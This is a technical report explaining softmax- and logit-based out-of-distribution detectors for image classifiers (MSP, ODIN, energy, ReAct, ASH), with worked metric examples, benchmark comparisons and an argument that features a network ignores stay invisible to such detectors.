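# Can softmax and logit-based out-of-distribution detectors fail when a network ignores the features that distinguish shifted inputs?

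## Classifiers, shifted inputs and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify pictures unlike those the network learned from, so that a person or a backup system can step in before anyone acts on the predicted class. A small experiment shows the difficulty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained LeNet-5, a small network design from the 1990s, to tell automobiles from trucks. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes. The researchers then gave the trained network pictures of dogs.

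The network classified the dogs as trucks with high confidence, and the distribution of its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to that on real trucks. The pictures plainly showed dogs, so mislabelled data cannot explain the result. The network was bound to assign a wrong class because neither of its two classes was dog, but its high confidence is a problem for the large family of detectors that rely on little else.

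### From picture to predicted class

One of those dogs enters the network as a grid of numbers, x, with three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. The larger part of the network, the encoder, transforms this grid layer by layer into a much shorter list of numbers, h. These are the activations of the last hidden layer, and together they form the representation. The final layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in h and adding a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that

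p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

Suppose the dog produces a logit of 1 for "car" and 5 for "truck". The probability of "truck" is then exp(5) / (exp(1) + exp(5)), or about 0.98. With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. A gap of 2 would still give 0.88, and only a gap of zero gives an even split. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential's fast growth as a reason softmax probabilities measure confidence poorly, since small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a lot and near-even outputs are uncommon even for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. The probabilities of "car" and "truck" must also add up to one,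 which leaves no share for "neither".

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues use it for properties of the picture, such as those that separate cars from trucks and that a dog may happen to share, but they also write of a "feature extractor", whose outputs are the numbers in h. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the first meaning when it describes an image as the product of a semantic feature, which influences the label, and a covariate feature, such as style or lighting, which does not. In this report, an input feature is always a property of the input, such as its colour, shape or background, and a unit is a single number in the representation. An input feature need not correspond to a single unit, since brown fur might change many units slightly, one unit a lot, or none.

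### What counts as a shifted input

The training pictures are a sample from a distribution, here photographs of cars and trucks like those in CIFAR-10. A new picture from that distribution is in-distribution (ID), and a picture from a different one is out-of-distribution (OOD). Strictly speaking, these terms describe where a picture came from, not its pixels.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some forty detection methods, proposes a stricter definition, which requires almost all of the new distribution to lie where the training distribution has practically no mass. Dogs are OOD under both definitions, but the two differ on mild shifts. A road with nine trucks to every car has a different distribution from a balanced training set, but each truck on it could have come from that set, so nothing there is OOD under the stricter definition.

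Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe work on "failure detection" that ignores the data's source and counts any input the classifier gets wrong as OOD, including an ordinary truck mistaken for a car. That definition may be more useful to someone who only wants to avoid errors, but defining OOD by source is better for testing whether a detector reacts to a change in the input.

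Shifts come in two main kinds. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, as dogs would be for the car-and-truck network. A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but leaves P(y|x), the right label for a given input, unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The right label for a truck is the same in both conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds as independent axes, and a dog photographed at night would be shifted along both.

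The border between them depends on the classifier. Yang and colleagues imagine a network whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual member of an old one. For the car-and-truck network, a borderline case is the "pickup truck" class in CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) mentions this class as an example of how similar CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are, although their classes are disjoint. A pickup is a semantic shift by the label list, even though most people would call it a truck.

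Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shifts. Zhang and colleagues think it should not, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a dog classifier should still classify it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the opposite view for medical images. They train on skin photographs without ink marks and count photographs with ink marks as OOD, because the marks degrade the classifier's performance and the accompanying records do not reveal them. This report counts both kinds of shift as OOD and names the kind where it affects the conclusion, because flagging a truck photographed at night is correct on only one of these views.

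### From score to decision

A detector computes a single number for each input, its score S(x). Conventions differ on the direction; here a higher score means more like the training data. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability, the largest class probability the network outputs, which for the dog above is 0.98. The decision then needs a threshold τ:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ; flag it as OOD if S(x) < τ.

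The surrounding system determines what happens after a detector flags an input. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention and a safe fallback among the possible responses.

Raising τ catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs. People setting τ seldom have examples of the OOD inputs the detector will face, but they have plenty of ID inputs. They therefore commonly choose the τ that accepts 95% of ID inputs, then check how many OOD inputs it also accepts. Ten invented scores, for five vehicles and five dogs, illustrate the calculation.

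| Score | Input | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | truck | ID |
| 0.98 | dog | OOD |
| 0.97 | car | ID |
| 0.94 | truck | ID |
| 0.90 | dog | OOD |
| 0.88 | car | ID |
| 0.80 | dog | OOD |
| 0.71 | truck | ID |
| 0.65 | dog | OOD |
| 0.55 | dog | OOD |

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower values are better. Accepting four of the five vehicles would give a true positive rate of only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, and the highest threshold that does so is 0.71. Three of the five dogs score above it, so FPR@95 is 60%.

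AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as τ moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. The five vehicles and five dogs form 25 vehicle-dog pairs. The truck at 0.99 outscores all five dogs, the car at 0.97 and the truck at 0.94 outscore four each, the car at 0.88 outscores three, and the truck at 0.71 outscores two. The vehicle therefore scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If dogs and vehicles had the same distribution of scores, AUROC would be 0.5 and FPR@95 would be 95%, the same as for random guessing.

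AUROC and FPR@95 can give rather different impressions of the same detector, because AUROC averages over every threshold, whereas FPR@95 depends on the few lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the truck at 0.71 had scored 0.91 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.88 and FPR@95 would fall from 60% to 40%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.72 to 0.80. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the maximum softmax probability on a CIFAR-10 network, using cropped pictures from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, as the OOD inputs. AUROC was 0.953, close to a perfect 1, but FPR@95 was 34.7%, meaning that about one OOD picture in three was accepted as ID.

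Neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose the invented detector, with its FPR@95 of 60%, receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It flags 40 of the 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in thirteen is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportions of the two groups.

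Papers also differ on which class they call positive, and this can change the reported FPR@95. Here, as in Liang and colleagues' work, ID inputs are positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich make OOD the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching all five dogs requires flagging every input that scores 0.98 or lower, including four of the five vehicles. The same detector and data therefore give an FPR@95 of 80% under this definition instead of 60%. AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed. FPR@95 values from different papers can be safely compared only after checking how each paper defines the metric.

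### Near and far

Benchmarks usually sort OOD inputs into near and far because inputs that resemble the training data are thought to be harder to detect, but there is no agreed rule for sorting them. *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, by Zhang and colleagues, sorts OOD inputs for the CIFAR benchmarks by image content. When CIFAR-10 is the training data, other pictures of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. Zhang and colleagues found such judgements too ambiguous for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

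How closely an input resembles the training data to a human eye is at best a rough guide to whether a detector will catch it. On ImageNet-1K, near OOD is harder largely because the grouping depended on results. The maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.76 on the near group and 0.85 on the far group. On CIFAR-10, where the grouping did not depend on results, the gap is smaller, with 0.88 for near and 0.91 for far. On CIFAR-100 the order reverses, with 0.80 for near and 0.78 for far. Anthony and colleagues found a sharper exception in skin photographs. One detector, which measures distances in the representation, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although red ink looks more like the reddish lesions the classifier was trained to examine.

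### Changed input, unchanged output

A network relies on an input feature if changing the feature alters the network's output, and ignores it if the output stays the same or nearly the same. Training can lead a network to ignore a feature, for instance when another property of the picture already determines the label. The car-and-truck experiment shows that whatever separates a dog from a truck made almost no difference to the network's confidence, but not which properties of a picture the network relied on.

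Suppose an input differs from the training data only in a feature the network ignores. The difference doesn't change the network's output, and the detector receives only that output. Can the detector still separate such inputs from familiar ones, and how much of detectors' error in practice arises this way?

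## The softmax baseline and its logit-based refinements

The detectors in this section all use a trained classifier without changing its weights. They differ in which of the network's values they combine into a score, and in their assumptions about how its outputs differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### The maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a score in 2016. As a formula it is

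S_MSP(x) = exp(z_max) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_max is the largest logit. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) spells out the assumption: a classifier gives ID inputs a high probability on their true class, and gives OOD inputs lower probabilities on every class.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax baseline on images, text and speech. They trained separate image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AUROC for detecting photographs of scenes as OOD was 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.91 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. The MNIST classifier reached 0.99 against uniform noise but only 0.85 against letters in printed typefaces.

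The results on text varied more. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews had an AUROC of 0.95 when the OOD inputs were reviews of consumer products. A topic classifier trained on 15 newsgroups had an AUROC of 0.75 when five other newsgroups were held out as OOD. The weakest result was 0.61, for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blogs. The same tagger had an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets, whose style is less like newswire.

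For speech, the researchers trained a network to recognise phones, which are basic speech sounds, in English recordings. The OOD inputs were the same recordings with background noise added, and recordings of Chinese. This kind of network predicts a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments, so they dropped the blank's logit before computing the probabilities.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results illustrate their warning against reading these probabilities as confidence. Their digit classifier gave pure Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, so it can work even when the values are far too high to be read as confidence. But the order can also be poor. On blog text, their part-of-speech tagger gave an average top probability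 of 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

The same paper also used MSP to detect the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. On CIFAR-10, it separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.93. A low MSP can therefore indicate an ID input that is hard to classify as well as an OOD input. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the effect on 56 ImageNet classifiers. MSP separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ID inputs with an AUROC of 0.68.

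### ODIN

In 2017, Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN (Out-of-Distribution detector for Neural networks), a five-step method that keeps the softmax score but changes what goes into it.

1. Run the picture x through the network and take the logits.
2. Divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, and compute the top probability from the results: S(x; T) = exp(z_max/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).
3. Work backwards through the network to find how log S(x; T) would respond to a tiny change in each of the picture's colour values. These slopes form the input gradient, ∇_x log S(x; T).
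4. Move every colour value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T)).
5. Run the altered picture x̃ through the network and use S(x̃; T) as the score.

The altered picture serves only for detection. If the detector accepts the input, the network classifies the original.

The temperature changes which logits matter. At T = 1 the exponential makes distant logits negligible, so the top probability depends almost entirely on the closest rivals. At a high temperature the exponential is nearly a straight line and all classes count. Liang and colleagues expand the softmax to show this. For N classes and a large T,

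S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (N − (1/T) Σ_i (z_max − z_i) + (1/2T²) Σ_i (z_max − z_i)²).

The first sum measures how far the top logit stands above the others. It raises the score and tended to be larger for ID pictures on their CIFAR-10 network, so it helps detection. The sum of squares was also larger for ID pictures when the first sum was similar, but it lowers the score, so it hurts detection. A high temperature removes most of this harm because the coefficient of the sum of squares shrinks as 1/T² rather than 1/T. They saw no further change above a temperature of about 100, and they prove that the detection error settles at a constant as T grows.

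An example in the paper suggests that ID pictures have this pattern because their logits reflect the similarities between classes that the network learned. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "dog" was close to the logit for "cat" and far above those for "car" and "truck". A cropped picture from Tiny ImageNet also produced one large logit, but the remaining logits were close together.

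The nudge in step 4 reverses a known attack. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly so as to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN makes the same kind of alteration to raise the probability of whichever class the network already prefers. Every colour value moves in its favourable direction, so to a first approximation

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · (sum of the absolute slopes).

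The score therefore rises most for pictures with steep slopes. Liang and colleagues found that ID pictures tended to have steeper slopes than OOD pictures, even when their softmax scores were equal, so the nudge widens the gap between the two groups' scores. They observed this in the networks and datasets they examined, but did not prove that it holds elsewhere. When ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

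The researchers chose both settings by trying ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and keeping the pair with the lowest FPR@95 on 8,925 pictures of natural scenes that they did not use for testing. This gave T = 1,000, with ε = 0.0014 for the CIFAR-10 network. ODIN thus needs some OOD inputs for tuning, although they need not always resemble the ones it will later have to detect. Tuning on Gaussian noise gave the same result on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as tuning on scenes, but tuning on one set of cropped scenes raised FPR@95 on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures from 7.5% to 14.9%.

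With the scene-tuned settings, ODIN accepted 4.3% of cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 34.7% for MSP. On CIFAR-100, ODIN's gains depended more on the OOD inputs. It reduced FPR@95 from 69.4% to 18.6% on cropped scenes, but only from 82.2% to 57.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures. Both methods accepted all the Gaussian noise inputs, which usually scored higher than real CIFAR-100 pictures (AUROC was 0.31 for MSP and 0.41 for ODIN).

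### The maximum logit and the energy score

Two other scores skip the softmax. The maximum logit is simply

S_max(x) = z_max.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2022) recommends using the largest logit as the score for classifiers with many similar classes. A network trained to distinguish a hundred dog breeds may give three of them about equally high logits for a clear photograph. The probability is then split among the three breeds, so MSP is low even though the photograph is in-distribution. The largest logit does not change when another class's logit rises.

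The maximum logit also reflects the absolute size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1 and 5 give the same MSP as logits of 11 and 15, although their maximum logits are 5 and 15. Using the maximum logit as a score therefore relies on familiar inputs producing a larger top logit, in addition to a clear preference for one class.

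To test it, Hendrycks, Basart and their co-authors collected more than 700,000 photographs of plants, animals and other organisms outside the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet-1K. Averaged over ten groups of organisms, AUROC for a convolutional network rose from 0.55 with MSP to 0.63 with the maximum logit. For a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, it rose from 0.54 to 0.62. These gains are real, but the MSP scores were close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On mammals, the transformer scored just below chance with either method.

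The maximum logit's advantage over MSP was much larger for networks that assign several labels to one picture, such as "person" and "bicycle". Softmax is poorly suited to this task because raising one label's probability lowers the others'. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, FPR@95 was 82.3% with MSP and 35.6% with the maximum logit. Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of these comparisons because, they said, such methods tune their settings on the same kinds of anomalies that appear in the test.

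The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines all the logits without normalising them. In the form that *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) attributes to them, it adds up the exponentials and takes the logarithm. With a temperature of 1,

S_energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The name comes from a convention in which energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy. Reversing the sign gives more familiar inputs higher scores. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the score as turning logits into a measure of how likely an input is to belong to the training distribution. Loosely, the score adds up the evidence for all the known classes, regardless of which one the network predicts.

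MSP, the maximum logit and energy are closely related. Let

δ = log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_max)),

where the sum runs over every class except the top one. This number is close to zero when the top logit has no near rival, and it grows to at most log K when all K classes tie, which is 1.10 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Then

- log S_MSP = −δ
- S_max = z_max
- S_energy = z_max + δ.

Taking the logarithm of MSP does not change how it ranks inputs, so writing it this way loses nothing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that the other classes' logits affect MSP and the energy score in opposite directions. A high logit for a second class lowers MSP, leaves the maximum logit unchanged and raises the energy score. The best choice of score depends on the network. In the same paper's tests, energy had the lowest FPR@95 on MobileNetV3, a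 small network for phones, and MSP did much worse. On a Swin Transformer, the maximum logit alone worked best.

### Two pictures and four scores

To illustrate the disagreement with invented logits, suppose a network has the classes "car", "truck" and "bird". Picture A shows a vehicle that is hard to classify, perhaps a van, and produces logits of 9.0 for "car", 8.0 for "truck" and −2.0 for "bird". Picture B produces 9.2, 5.2 and 5.2, so one class is clearly ahead and the other two are tied. In Liang and colleagues' account, A has the pattern of a familiar input and B has the pattern of an unfamiliar one.

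For A, MSP is exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(8) + exp(−2)), or 0.731. At a temperature of 10, the logits become 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2, and the top probability is 2.460 / (2.460 + 2.226 + 0.819), or 0.447. The energy score is log(exp(9) + exp(8) + exp(−2)), or 9.313. The table's values for B are calculated the same way.

| Score | Picture A | Picture B | Scored as more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.731 | 0.965 | B |
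| MSP at temperature 10 | 0.447 | 0.427 | A |
| Maximum logit | 9.0 | 9.2 | B |
| Energy | 9.313 | 9.236 | A |

MSP scores A much lower than B because A's "car" and "truck" logits are close. At temperature 10, the distant "bird" logit also affects the score. A's top logit exceeds the other two by 6 on average, compared with 4 for B, so A now ranks higher. The maximum logit puts B slightly ahead, at 9.2 to 9.0. Energy starts from the same two numbers but adds 0.313 to A for its strong second class and only 0.036 to B, which puts A ahead.

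None of the four methods orders every pair correctly. If A were an ordinary van and B a photograph of a dog, temperature scaling and energy would order them correctly. If A were a tractor that shares features with both cars and trucks, and B an ordinary car, MSP and the maximum logit would order them correctly.

### Clipping and pruning activations

Another group of methods, called activation shaping, changes the representation h before it reaches the final layer and then usually computes the energy score from the new logits.

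Sun, Guo and Li, in *ReAct* (2021), noticed that OOD pictures tend to drive a few units of the last hidden layer to unusually high values, while ID pictures activate the units more evenly. A single outsized unit can produce a large logit by itself. ReAct therefore caps every unit at a limit c:

h̄ = min(h, c), applied to each unit separately.

In an invented example, a layer has three units whose weights for "truck" are 1, 1 and 0.8. An OOD picture with activations of 0.4, 0.7 and 6.0 produces a "truck" logit of 5.9. Capping activations at 1 reduces the last one to 1.0 and the logit to 1.9. For an ID picture with activations of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, the cap only reduces the logit from 2.58 to 2.50, which is now higher than the OOD picture's.

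Sun and colleagues set the clipping limit from the training distribution, and the value that 90% of ID activations fall below worked best in their tests. They chose this percentile using images of Gaussian noise. On a ResNet-50 convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, clipping reduced the energy score's average FPR@95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. Clipping at the 65th percentile removed so much of the ordinary signal that FPR@95 rose to 74.6%.

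ASH, by Djurisic and colleagues (2023), sets the smallest activations to zero and rescales the rest. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which tests detectors on recordings of brain activity, uses a version called ASH-S that prunes 65% of the activations before computing the energy score. A later method, SCALE, keeps the exponential rescaling of ASH-S but drops the pruning. Removing the largest activations and removing the smallest have both improved benchmark results, which hints that these gains may depend on details of the network as much as on the inputs.

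### How the scores rank now

All three refinements improved on MSP in Sun and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, where average FPR@95 was 67.0% for MSP, 58.4% for energy, 56.5% for ODIN and 31.4% for energy with ReAct. But *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) had already compared methods on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found their relative performance inconsistent across pairs.

Changing the training data is enough to reverse the ranking of OOD scores. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, tested six scores on a CIFAR-10 network. On the far-OOD datasets, MSP accepted 31.7% of OOD inputs, ReAct 44.9% and SCALE 67.5%, although SCALE is among the strong methods on ImageNet-1K. When they retrained the network with a different loss, all six scores had nearly the same far-OOD AUROC, about 0.97. Much of the apparent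 difference between the scoring formulas therefore came from the network.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests eight networks on the same pictures. Its OOD inputs are 655 mislabeled pictures from ImageNet-1K's validation set that show an object from outside the dataset's thousand classes. They were collected in the same way as the ID pictures, so a detector has little besides the object itself to distinguish them by. The table gives FPR@95 and then AUROC for three of the eight networks. ViT-B/16 and EVA02-L are vision transformers.

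| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% / 0.718 | 78.3% / 0.755 | 70.5% / 0.744 |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% / 0.718 | 74.4% / 0.786 | 67.8% / 0.720 |
| Energy | 88.9% / 0.715 | 74.5% / 0.783 | 67.2% / 0.689 |
| Energy with ReAct | 96.9% / 0.545 | 78.5% / 0.762 | 66.7% / 0.704 |
| ASH-S | 86.4% / 0.704 | 95.7% / 0.560 | 87.2% / 0.654 |

The standard error of an FPR@95 on 655 pictures can reach almost two points, so the smallest gaps in the table mean little, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss. ReAct, which had nearly halved the energy score's FPR@95 on ResNet-50 in 2021, here raises it from 88.9% to 96.9%. ASH-S does tolerably on ResNet-50 and very badly on ViT-B/16. Whether energy beats MSP depends on the metric. Energy has the lower FPR@95 on seven of the eight networks, but MSP has the higher AUROC on five. No score in the table comes close to solving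 the task, and neither do the other detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried. Variants of the Mahalanobis score, which measures distances in the representation, had the best FPR@95 on most of the networks, but the lowest FPR@95 in the whole comparison was still 64.4%.

To find the source of such reversals, Krumpl and colleagues also fixed the architecture, comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet that differ only in their training recipe. Among 21 detectors, SCALE had the best average rank (5.15) and ASH was also near the top, while MSP was among the lower-ranked. But ReAct, ASH and SCALE performed at or near their best on the original recipe, which researchers had probably used to develop them. Newer recipes that blend training images or otherwise discourage extreme outputs change the activations that these methods clip or rescale. They also narrow the range of the maximum logits,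 so ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

In the same study, the kind of OOD dataset accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of recipe and detector accounted for 21%, more than either did separately. A detector ranking from one network is therefore a rather poor predictor of the ranking on another.

Which score works best also depends on the severity of the shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, grouped OOD datasets by their distance from the training data, as measured by a separate vision-language model. On a convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were the most consistently strong scores for near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the representation performed best as the distance grew. On vision transformers, no score was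 consistently best for near shifts, and softmax-based scores were strongest at the older task of detecting misclassified ID inputs.

MSP is a weak default on large classifiers, and energy or the maximum logit is often somewhat better. ReAct and ASH can improve detection a great deal or make it worse, and the only way to find out is to test them on the network in question. The differences among the logit-based scores are small compared with the error they share. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes absent from ImageNet-1K, Li and colleagues found an FPR@95 on ResNet-50 of 77.4% for MSP, 80.4% for the maximum logit and 77.8% for energy. Averaged over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD inputs, and the other logit-based scores also averaged above 60%.

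These detectors may make such similar errors because their formulas use much of the same information. MSP, the maximum logit and energy are all computed from the logits. ODIN also uses the logits' gradients with respect to the input, and ReAct and ASH start one layer earlier. If an input differs only in a feature the network ignores, whether any of these quantities can change depends on where in the network that feature is lost.

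| Score | How it is computed | What it reads from the network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest softmax probability | Logits only |
| MSP with temperature | Largest softmax probability after dividing the logits by T | Logits only |
| Maximum logit | Largest logit | Logits only |
| Energy | Logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits | Logits only |
| ODIN | MSP with temperature, after a nudge to the input | Logits plus input gradient |
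| ReAct | Usually energy, after capping high activations | Hidden activations |
| ASH | Energy, after zeroing low activations and rescaling the rest | Hidden activations |

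## The argument that an ignored feature is invisible to the detector

Two inputs that produce the same logits receive the same score from any logit-based detector. The argument that an ignored feature defeats such detectors relies on this fact and two further conditions.

1. The score depends on the input only through the logits: S(x) = g(z(x)), where z(x) is the list of logits and g is the scoring formula.
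2. The logits stay the same when feature s changes and everything else about the input stays fixed.
3. The shifted input x′ differs from some familiar input x only in s.

The second and third premises together imply that z(x′) = z(x). Applying the same formula to the same logits gives S(x′) = S(x), so any threshold that accepts x also accepts x′.

The deduction is mathematical, and the first premise holds by definition for MSP at any temperature, the maximum logit and energy. The argument doesn't depend on the form of g, so it applies to any other way of combining the logits. It also makes two empirical claims, that a particular trained network's logits ignore s and that the shifted input matches a familiar one in everything else. Photographs rarely satisfy the second claim exactly, but the argument still holds if the input differs in any number of features, provided that the network ignores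 all of them.

### Red circles, blue squares and a red square

Suppose a training set contains only red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. Let c be colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and s be shape (1 for circle, −1 for square). The colour network has learned the logits (3c, −3c) for A and B, and the mixed network has learned (1.5(c + s), −1.5(c + s)).

On a red circle, the colour network's logits are 3 and −3. MSP is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or 0.9975. At a temperature of 10, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.646. The maximum logit is 3, and the energy score is log(exp(3) + exp(−3)), or about 3.0025. A red square also has c = 1, so it gets the same four scores. The table shows MSP for both networks on more inputs.

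| Input | c | s | Colour network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (training) | 1 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| Blue square (training) | −1 | −1 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| Red square | 1 | −1 | 0.9975 | 0.5 |
| Blue circle | −1 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.5 |
| Grey circle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| Intensely red circle | 2 | 1 | 0.999994 | 0.9999 |
| Intensely red, halfway between circle and square | 2 | 0 | 0.999994 | 0.9975 |

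The networks produce the same logits on every training picture, so their accuracy and training loss are identical. They differ on the red square because colour and shape always indicate the same class in the training set. The mixed network adds the conflicting evidence from the square's colour and shape and gets zero, so a detector using its MSP flags the picture.

The mixed network also misses some shifted inputs because its logits depend only on the sum c + s. For example, it gives an intensely red shape halfway between a circle and a square the same score as a red circle. Relying on more features makes it harder for a shifted input to go unnoticed, but in this network, changes in color and shape can still cancel out.

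The colour network's detector can still flag some OOD inputs, such as the grey circle. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, find that, roughly, an OOD input must fall closer to a decision boundary than about 95% of the training data for softmax confidence to flag it, when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The grey circle meets this condition because it lies on the network's decision boundary, where the two logits are equal.

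The intensely red circle lies further from the boundary than any training picture, so it counts as more familiar than the training data on every score. The network relies on colour, so this failure doesn't come from ignoring a feature. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) attribute such errors to the shape of a softmax classifier's class regions, which extend well beyond the training data. In networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, scaling up an input approximately scales up its representation, which raises confidence. Pearce and colleagues doubt that this matters much for photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit.

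Vernekar and colleagues conclude that neither a classifier's outputs nor its representation can in principle determine whether an input is OOD, because the classifier learns both from ID data alone. The example supports only the narrower claim that training doesn't guarantee a low score for an OOD input, since both networks give the grey circle a low score and one of them gives the red square a low score.

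### Losing a feature in the encoder or in the last layer

The logits (3c, −3c) could come from an encoder that outputs a single unit, h = c, and so discards shape. They could also come from an encoder that outputs two units, h = (c, s), followed by a last layer that gives s a weight of zero. Every logit-based score is the same in both cases, but a score computed from the representation can detect the red square only in the second case.

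When h = c, the red square and the red circle share a representation. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap and point out that no uncertainty measure that uses only the final activations can distinguish such inputs. Others call it feature collapse, as in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that geometry-based scores fail here because an OOD input with the same representation as an ID input also has the same distance to each class centre and the same estimated density. ReAct and ASH also start from h, so they give both inputs the same score.

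Li and colleagues produced something close to this with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD inputs. The representations of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the distance-based Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Logit-based scores can't avoid this overlap either, because the network computes its logits from the same representation.

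A poor result from one distance measure does not prove that the encoder has discarded the difference, though. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that a distance to ID statistics dilutes evidence found in only a few directions of the representation. A linear classifier trained on labelled ID and shifted inputs can pick out those directions, so it is a better test of whether the encoder has kept the difference. A deployed detector usually lacks those labels.

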